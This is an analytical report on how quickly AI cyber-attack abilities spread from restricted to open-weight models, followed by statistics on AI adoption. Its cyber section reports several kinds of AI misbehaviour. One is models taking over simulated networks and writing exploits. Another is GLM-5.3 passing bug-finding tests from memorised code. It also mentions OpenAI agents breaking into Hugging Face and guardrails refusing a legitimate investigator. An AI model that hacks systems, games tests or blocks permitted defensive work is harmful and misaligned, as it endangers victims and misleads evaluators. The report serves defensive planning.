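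OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

### The British comparison of July 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI measured the gap by testing the two candidates for best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

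The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill. AISI graded 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

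The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task.

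AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and many narrow tasks.

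The open-weight models were much cheaper on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold difference. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. The comparison shows the saving only on work that the open-weight models could already do reliably.

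AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company.

The lag of 4 to 7 months describes how an unrestricted ability spread, because the public could use the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. Those models came out before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

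### The American assessment

The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same open-weight model separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which gives the same four-month lag as AISI's narrow tasks. The model's overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so by CAISI's measure GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in overall ability.

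GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 38, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57. SecureWorld headlined its *Alert* with the claim that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos", but this referred to finding bugs, which is a separate skill. The independent test behind the claim covered one type of flaw and compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

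CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits without giving a harmful purpose. Anyone who runs the weights can remove the model's refusals.

### An open-weight model finishes the network

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment came out on 23 July, four days before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. The closed-model results in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

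| Model | Who could use it | Result on the 32-step network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Chosen organisations | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | The public, with safeguards | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Anyone with the hardware | Reached step 11 on average |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Anyone with the hardware | Finished 1 of 10, reached step 17 on average |

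A single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps completed is more informative. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. The same assessment also tested exploit development on ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The leading models achieved full control of the target program for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

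An unreliable cyber ability is more useful when failed attempts have few consequences. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker can keep trying on a test network, but in a real company the first failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Publishing the weights also didn't make Kimi K3 usable on home computers. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they would fill the memory of 44 of the gaming cards described earlier. A criminal group with money could still rent suitable hardware.

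In the same month, Kimi K3 was only three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's general index. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible explanation. If that is right, restricting a model's release also delays followers by keeping them from training on its answers.

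### Whether GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 arrived a month after Kimi K3 and did much better at developing exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance.

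Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when customers and officials worry about open ones, so its result needs support from other sources. Z.ai provides some, reporting that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, and Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results.

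GLM-5.3 had caught up with April's Mythos Preview but still trailed August's Mythos 5, which Z.ai put at 78.0 per cent on the same test. In another Z.ai test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 led only on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws, by 84.5 per cent to 83.8. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 on CyberGym in April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Since the test barely separates two generations of Anthropic's models, GLM-5.3's narrow lead is weak evidence that it is more capable than Mythos 5.

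Broader estimates disagree about whether GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| U.S. standards institute (NIST), CAISI's parent body | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber version of its index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

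The fourth figure comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and the fifth from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which dates the estimate to 16 October 2026. Counting back NIST's four months from 28 August gives late April, after Mythos Preview appeared, so on that estimate the restricted ability had become public in under five months. Counting back Epoch's six to seven months gives a date between late January and late February, before Mythos Preview appeared, so on that estimate the ability was not yet public. Before GLM-5.3 came out, a separate study by the security firm Lyptus Research put open-weight models in general 5.7 months behind, between the two estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes the study.

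Tests of long attacks support the slower estimate. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Irregular's view that GLM-5.3 was following a progression the firm had seen in closed models from GPT-5.2 onwards, which would put the start of that progression eight months earlier. In a different test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code, and it drew on its memory of the original code in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Tests on famous software can therefore overstate how well a model would do on code it has never seen.

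In November two open-weight models led a test by another firm, A Security. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in new web applications, and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists closed competitors from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so Anthropic's restricted models weren't included. The test suggests that open-weight models have nearly caught up at finding common flaws in ordinary websites, a much easier task than those that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

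Exploit development was the fastest skill to spread beyond restricted access, taking about 143 days. For complete attacks on a network, the best open-weight results were still well below Mythos Preview's six in ten.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between these stages the "adaptation buffer". It is the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't yet do it. Defenders can use it to repair software, train staff and plan for recovery.

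Toner starts from the falling cost of reaching any given level of AI ability. A government can track who leads in AI by watching the few largest developers, but to keep a particular ability from criminals permanently, it would have to watch more people every year as the computing power required shrinks. She concludes that permanent restriction would be both ineffective and oppressive, but that temporary restriction is worthwhile if society uses the time to prepare. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related argument, that restriction depends on a single chokepoint while resilience spreads defences across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, from 2024, had already called for more work on adaptation alongside efforts to control the models.

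The buffer can be written as

B = t(spread) − t(warning)

and it is long enough only if B exceeds A, the time that defenders need. Toner names two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the spread, or forecasters can give the warning earlier.

The warning for Mythos Preview came on 7 April at the latest. Counting from that date, the buffer (B) was 111 days if Kimi K3's single completed attack marks the spread of the ability, or 143 days if GLM-5.3's exploit results do. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the latter figure from 129 days, an increase of 11 per cent. If Epoch's broader measure is right, the buffer had not ended by the end of August.

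Forecasting added little, because anyone planning from the published trend would have expected the ability later than it came. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over the five months to April, task length would have grown 1.5-fold at the first rate and 2.1-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend.

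Whether 143 days was enough depends on A, which varies widely. A browser maker can repair a flaw in days, but a hospital may run the same equipment for years. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, making this point about ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week. Publishing a fix also carries a risk, because it shows attackers the flaw and users may not receive the update for weeks. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn a browser's published security fixes into working attacks before the updates had reached users. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

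Restricted release also keeps the ability from most defenders. Glasswing's members could search their own software with Mythos Preview, while everyone else had only the warning. Safeguards on public models can make this worse, because a classifier may be unable to tell an investigator from an intruder. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, guardrails on American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation. It turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model four months behind the American ones.

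Toner worries that her approach could fail if someone finds techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. What happened with GLM-5.3 resembles this. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stages of training. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so other groups with enough money and skill could in principle have improved them without announcing it or waiting two weeks.

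Forecasts that summer allowed for more time. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reported that most assessments expected China either to have such models already or to develop them in slightly under a year. For exploit development, the early end of that range was more accurate.

### A harder network and the next buffer

In December 2026 AISI reported a result that gives a new starting date for measuring how long a cyber ability stays restricted. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the test "was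 solved the first time we used it".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so these figures describe abilities that OpenAI withholds from ordinary customers. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a set-up mistake let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. But AISI says larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could all improve the models' results.

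If the lag of 4 to 7 months applies from Astra's release on 3 September, an open-weight model should be able to take over Zero Energy between early January and early April 2027. The slower lag of 2025 would put the date between March and July. A forecast needs to state how many attempts must succeed, because one success in ten, like Kimi K3's, would be enough if any completion counts but not if the ability must be reliable. The forecast also depends on AISI testing the leading open-weight models on the network soon after their release.

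## Who uses AI, and in which countries

Companies don't restrict most AI abilities this way, and anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to company announcements collected in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

### What 1.2 billion weekly users shows

The figure is good evidence that people want ChatGPT and can easily get it, but weaker evidence of how many people use AI, how often they use it or how capable their AI is.

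OpenAI claimed to have one billion users more than once in 2026, because it changed the period it was counting over. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) notes that the company claimed one billion monthly users in June. At the end of July, the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gave no period. In August, the company claimed one billion weekly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A graph that mixed these figures would show no growth over the summer, though a billion users is harder to reach in a week than in a month.

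Weekly users may open ChatGPT once a week or every day. If they use it on d days a week on average, then

daily users = weekly users × d / 7

With 1.2 billion weekly users, about 340 million are active on a typical day if the average user is active two days a week, and about 860 million if the average is five days.

OpenAI counts accounts rather than people, so someone with separate work and personal accounts may count twice, and a family that shares an account may count once. As a rough check, Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of the world's 15- to 64-year-olds used any generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026. About 5.3 billion people are that age, so this comes to about one billion users across all such products, no more than OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT alone in June. OpenAI's count probably includes duplicates and people outside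 that age range, Microsoft's estimate may be too low, or both.

More than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT in December 2026, about one in twelve weekly users, up from about one in fifteen in February. Subscribers also get abilities that free users don't. Mediasat describes one example, OpenAI's "dots", which are agents that watch a user's email and calendar and act without being asked. They come only with plans that cost at least $20 a month, and OpenAI hasn't said whether free users will get them.

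That subscription costs $240 a year. At the average incomes given in The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026), that would be about 0.3 per cent of a person's yearly income in the United States and 9 per cent in India, unless OpenAI charged Indians less.

Even people with access to a company's stronger models often use weaker ones. In Anthropic's data for spring 2026, its Opus models accounted for 54 per cent of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, but only 10 per cent of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. A count of AI users therefore includes many people who rarely use models close to the frontier.

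### Microsoft's estimates by country

Microsoft publishes the widest set of country estimates. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from anonymous records of activity on Microsoft's platforms in 147 economies and scales them up to represent each country's whole working-age population, adjusting for internet access and for the devices and operating systems people use.

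In the second quarter of 2026 the United Arab Emirates led the world in generative AI use at 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore at 64.3 and Ireland at 49.9, as Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* gives 33 per cent for the United States and 32.3 for Germany. The United States is thus well behind the leaders in use, although OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

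These figures are less certain for some countries than the decimal places make them look. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft uses the regional average where it has too little data. Several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. Our World in Data also warns that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the estimates leave out AI features in other software, such as office programs.

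Household surveys provide a check on estimates based on company logs. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates yearly national surveys of representative samples of the population. In 2025 about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU said they had used generative AI, with nearly half saying so in Denmark and about a fifth in Italy. Yet Microsoft's estimates for the second half of that year were almost the same for both countries, at 28.7 per cent for Denmark and 27.8 per cent for Italy. People answering a survey may forget what they used or not realise that it was AI, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between Denmark and Italy in the survey. Microsoft's figures are probably better for following the world trend than for ranking countries.

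Use can rise quickly when models improve in a country's language. South Korea's user share grew by 43 per cent between June 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links this growth to GPT-5's better Korean. Japan's user share grew by 34 per cent. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. The timing doesn't prove that language was the cause, since new Japanese government policies took effect in the same period. But even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found unusually low use in places such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages appear in little training data.

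### How the Anthropic usage index works

Anthropic measures something narrower, the use of its own Claude models. Its usage index is

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age people

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In May 2026 Tunisia accounted for 0.27 per cent of Claude use and had an index of 1.40, according to THD's *la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays pour l'utilisation de Claude*. These figures imply that Tunisia has about 0.19 per cent of working-age people, so its 0.23 per cent share of Claude use a month earlier gives an index of about 1.2. Coursework rose from 43 to 52 per cent of Tunisian conversations between the two months, so the school calendar may explain part of the increase.

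Because the countries' shares add up to 100 per cent, the index can fall in a country where use is growing. If Tunisians doubled their use of Claude while worldwide use tripled, Tunisia's index would drop from 1.40 to 0.93.

El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* lists per-capita values for Claude use from the June 2026 update, which covers 121 countries. Australia leads with 6.40, Brazil's use is nearly proportional to its population, at 0.96, and Haiti has 0.14. India uses more Claude than any country except the United States, but The Indian Express reports that it ranks 101st of 116 countries per working-age person. Four Indian states account for over half of the country's use, and 45 per cent of the tasks are related to software.

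Claude use is more uneven across countries than AI use in general. Australia's Claude usage index is 6.40, while its AI user share in Microsoft's first-quarter data is 39.5 per cent, only 2.2 times the world average. Part of the difference comes from Claude's popularity with programmers. The index also reflects how much each person uses Claude, so countries may differ more in how heavily people use AI than in how many use it, but one company's customers are too narrow a sample to establish this.

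### Whether poorer countries are catching up

Microsoft groups countries into the Global North, which is mostly richer, and the Global South. The latest quarter's figures come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
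| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the two groups, measured in percentage points, has widened in every edition. The ratio between them rose early in 2026 and then stayed about the same, because use grew by about 5 per cent in both groups in the latest quarter.

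Anthropic's data also pointed to a widening gap between countries. PPC Land reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 per cent in November 2025. If use per person were the same everywhere, 20 of the roughly 120 countries would account for a sixth. However, each figure covers only about a week of use, and Anthropic released a new model during the February week, which may have attracted more users in some countries than in others. Within the United States, by contrast, Anthropic found in November 2025 that states with low use were gaining faster than the rest.

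Internet access accounts for much of the gap in AI use between North and South. Microsoft puts access at 90.1 per cent in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing the first-quarter user shares by these figures suggests that about 31 per cent of people online in the North used AI, compared with 23 per cent in the South. Counting only people online lowers the ratio of the North's share to the South's from 1.79 to 1.30. Cheaper or more open models wouldn't help people who are offline, so this part of the gap isn't evidence that a few companies are withholding AI from poorer countries.

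People in the two groups also use AI for different things. Infobae reports that searching for information is the most common use in the North, while learning and acquiring skills stand out in the South. THD found that 28 per cent of Claude conversations in Tunisia in May were for work, compared with 43 per cent worldwide.

### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The share of people using the technology, plotted over time, looks like a stretched S. The usual equation for it is the logistic curve:

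s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share of people using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that share approaches, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. The share grows at a rate of r · s · (1 − s/K). Growth is slow at the start because new users often learn from existing ones, who are still rare, and slow at the end because few potential users are left.

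A gap in percentage points can therefore widen even when the follower isn't falling further behind in time. Suppose two countries follow the same curve towards 100 per cent, with r at 0.5 a year, and one is always three years behind the other. When the leader is at 20 per cent, the follower is at 5. The gap grows from 15 points to 36, when the countries are at 68 and 32 per cent, then shrinks to 14, when they are at 95 and 81.

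Fitting such a curve to Microsoft's figures for the year to mid-2026 gives an r of about 0.31 in the North and 0.25 in the South, so the South is falling slightly further behind even by this measure. If the South stayed on its curve, it would reach the North's current share in about three years.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate before growth has clearly levelled off. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, 800 million in October, 900 million in February 2026 and a billion in August, so each extra hundred million took longer than the last. A logistic curve through those four points has a ceiling of roughly 1.1 billion. About a month after the August figure, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion, which is already above that ceiling. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in 60 days. New features,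 the start of the school year or a change in counting might each explain the jump.

### Electricity, mobile phones and the internet

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived sooner. Electricity took decades to reach many countries, while mobile phones and the internet took much less time.

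A technology can reach a country without being used much there. A country can have power stations for a century, for example, and still generate little electricity per person. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in when they adopted technologies but widened in how intensively they used them.

AI adoption looks similar so far. Less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft could estimate AI use in 147 economies, so the delay in first adoption was very short for most countries. The amount of use varies far more, and Australia's Claude index is about 46 times Haiti's. But Comin and his colleagues had decades of data, and a few years of AI data are not enough to tell whether these differences will last.

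Comparisons with earlier technologies tend to make AI's spread look more impressive than it is. Dataconomy (2025) cites Anthropic as saying that personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes, electricity took over 30 years to reach farms, and the internet took about five years to reach the adoption that generative AI reached in two. But electricity companies had to run wires to every farm and families had to buy computers, whereas a chatbot is a website that people can open on a device they already own. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people still lack the basics needed to use AI. AI can reach them no faster than electricity, internet access and digital skills do.

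AI itself also changes much more over time than electricity did. A kilowatt-hour could do the same work in 1960 as in 1930, so economists can compare countries by counting kilowatt-hours. Counting AI users doesn't measure how much AI can do for each of them, so countries could converge in the share of people who use AI while the gaps in what those people can do with it widen.

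## How many firms use AI, and how much

The best public record of how many firms use AI comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks American businesses about it every two weeks. In the newest results, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent said they used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates each release. The figure was 3.7 per cent in September 2023. The Bureau has changed its question twice since then, so some of the rise comes from those changes rather than from more firms using AI.

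### Whom the Bureau asks, and what

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a survey that draws a new sample each year of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, from nearly every industry except farming. The Bureau divides the sample into six panels of roughly 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each firm every twelve weeks.

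The survey is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10 per cent over one twelve-week round. The Bureau gives more weight to firms in states, industries and size groups that respond less often. But if AI users are more willing to respond than similar firms that don't use AI, this weighting can't correct for it, and the published share of firms using AI is too high by an unknown amount.

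Until the autumn of 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". From 17 November 2025 it asked about use in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements should have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

### The jump at the change of wording

The share of firms using AI reached 10 per cent in September 2025 under the old survey question, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. The first result under the new question, two months later, was 17.3 per cent.

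In April 2026, 19.8 per cent of firms were using AI. If the rise between the two earlier figures had continued at the same speed on an S-shaped curve, half of all firms would have been using it by about then. Someone who saw only those two figures could have concluded that AI had taken off.

The two series can't be joined exactly, because the Bureau didn't ask both questions in the same survey and a government shutdown left a six-week gap between the series. An approximate join works best in log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share of firms using AI. The logistic curve described for countries becomes a straight line on this scale if its ceiling is 100 per cent, with a slope equal to the curve's speed, r.

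1. On the old question, the log-odds rose from −3.26 in September 2023 (3.7 per cent) to −2.20 in September 2025 (10 per cent), or 0.53 a year.
2. At the break they jumped by 0.63, to −1.56. Two months of ordinary growth explain about 0.08 of that.
3. The other 0.55 is the estimated effect of the wording. It multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.7.

Applying that factor to the older figures raises 3.7 per cent to about 6 per cent for September 2023, and 10 per cent to about 16 per cent for two years later. The joined series reaches 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, with no sudden jump along the way. Growth on the new question has been about 0.50 a year, nearly the same as on the old one.

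This join is good enough for the national trend but poor for finer breakdowns. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) found that the reported share rose at the break by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing, which multiplied the odds by roughly 1.7 and 2.8. Manufacturers apparently had much more AI in their offices than on their production lines, and a single national factor would understate their earlier use.

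*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the corporate card company Ramp, supports the change to a broader question but reports that a Census economist objected to losing the trend from 2023 to 2025.

A second break in the series followed within a year, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the old name and a new list of examples. In the first results, the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, though nobody has established that the new name was the cause. Among firms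 that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. A forecast that relies on this series needs a rule for handling further changes in wording.

### Extending the line

Rounded figures from the broad question, 18 per cent in mid-December 2025 and 22 per cent in early August 2026, are enough to draw a line:

r = [ln(0.22 / 0.78) − ln(0.18 / 0.82)] / (8/12) = (−1.27 + 1.52) / 0.67 ≈ 0.38 a year

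The line reaches half of all firms, where the log-odds are zero, about 3.3 years (1.27 / 0.38) after August 2026, in late 2029. It reaches 80 per cent, where the log-odds are 1.39, in about 2033.

Two points can't show whether the growth is a straight line on this scale, or how much of the difference between them is noise. Rounding alone could move the projected date when half of all firms use AI between early 2029 and early 2031, because "18" could be anything from 17.5 to 18.5 and "22" anything from 21.5 to 22.5. Results also vary from one survey to the next. The share fell from 18.9 per cent in late January to 17.5 per cent two weeks later, and it's unlikely that one in fourteen AI-using firms stopped using it in that time.

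Kent Applied's table lists 24 surveys on the broad question from before it became a question about "SI". Fitting a line through them gives different dates depending on which surveys are included.

| Surveys used | Growth in log-odds per year | Half of firms | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounded points, December and August | 0.38 | Late 2029 | 2033 |
| First 12 (to 19 April 2026) | 0.39 | Late 2029 | Mid-2033 |
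| All 24 (to 4 October 2026) | 0.50 | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |
| Last 12 (from 3 May 2026) | 0.65 | Mid-2028 | August 2030 |

The two-point line was already too low by October, at 23.0 per cent against the survey's 24.6. Growth seems to have sped up from May. The Bureau's switch to its new yearly sample at the end of July might account for some of the later rise, but the acceleration began before the switch.

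All four lines assume that every firm will eventually use AI. If the ceiling were 60 per cent, a curve through the first and last of the 24 surveys would reach half of firms around the end of 2029, a year later than without that ceiling, and would never reach 80 per cent. We can't tell which ceiling is right from the lower part of the curve, as ChatGPT's user numbers have shown. Early 2029 is a reasonable central guess for when half of firms will use AI, but I would put little weight on any forecast about reaching 80 per cent.

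Firms' own plans are a useful check on shorter forecasts. The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. According to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by TechInformed, just over 20 per cent expected to in late 2025, and just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Firms' predictions were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than 25 per cent in six months and it grew by 14 per cent.

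### Why other surveys find two, three or four times as much

At the end of 2025, a reader could have found any of these figures for AI use at work in the United States.

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its staff | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work (a household survey) | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI (a survey of executives) | 78% |

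The second figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and the others from Allen. Firm size explains much of the spread. Only 0.9 per cent of American firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56 per cent of the workforce. By October 2026, about 41 per cent of these firms used AI, compared with 21 to 23 per cent of firms with fewer than 20 staff, according to Willison's averages. Firms with one to four people were slightly more likely to use it than those a little larger.

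Firm size can't explain the gap between 32 and 78 per cent, since both figures give big employers more weight. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think the question is about substantial use, that some don't know what their colleagues are doing, and that executives may feel pressure to say they have adopted AI.

More than half of businesses in Ramp's payment records paid for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Companies that use Ramp's cards and software are not representative of American employers, so the Census figure is a better estimate of the share of firms using AI. The household survey is the best of the three sources for the share of workers using AI.

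### How much the users use it

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and least often production, distribution and sourcing. Two-thirds used it only to help with existing tasks. Two per cent of firms had made AI-related job cuts.

Time spent using AI is also low. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Allen reports that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used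 it every day in the previous week.

Small businesses show the widest gap between using AI and relying on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, in which 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably more ambitious than most, so the low rate of full integration is more informative than the high rate of use.

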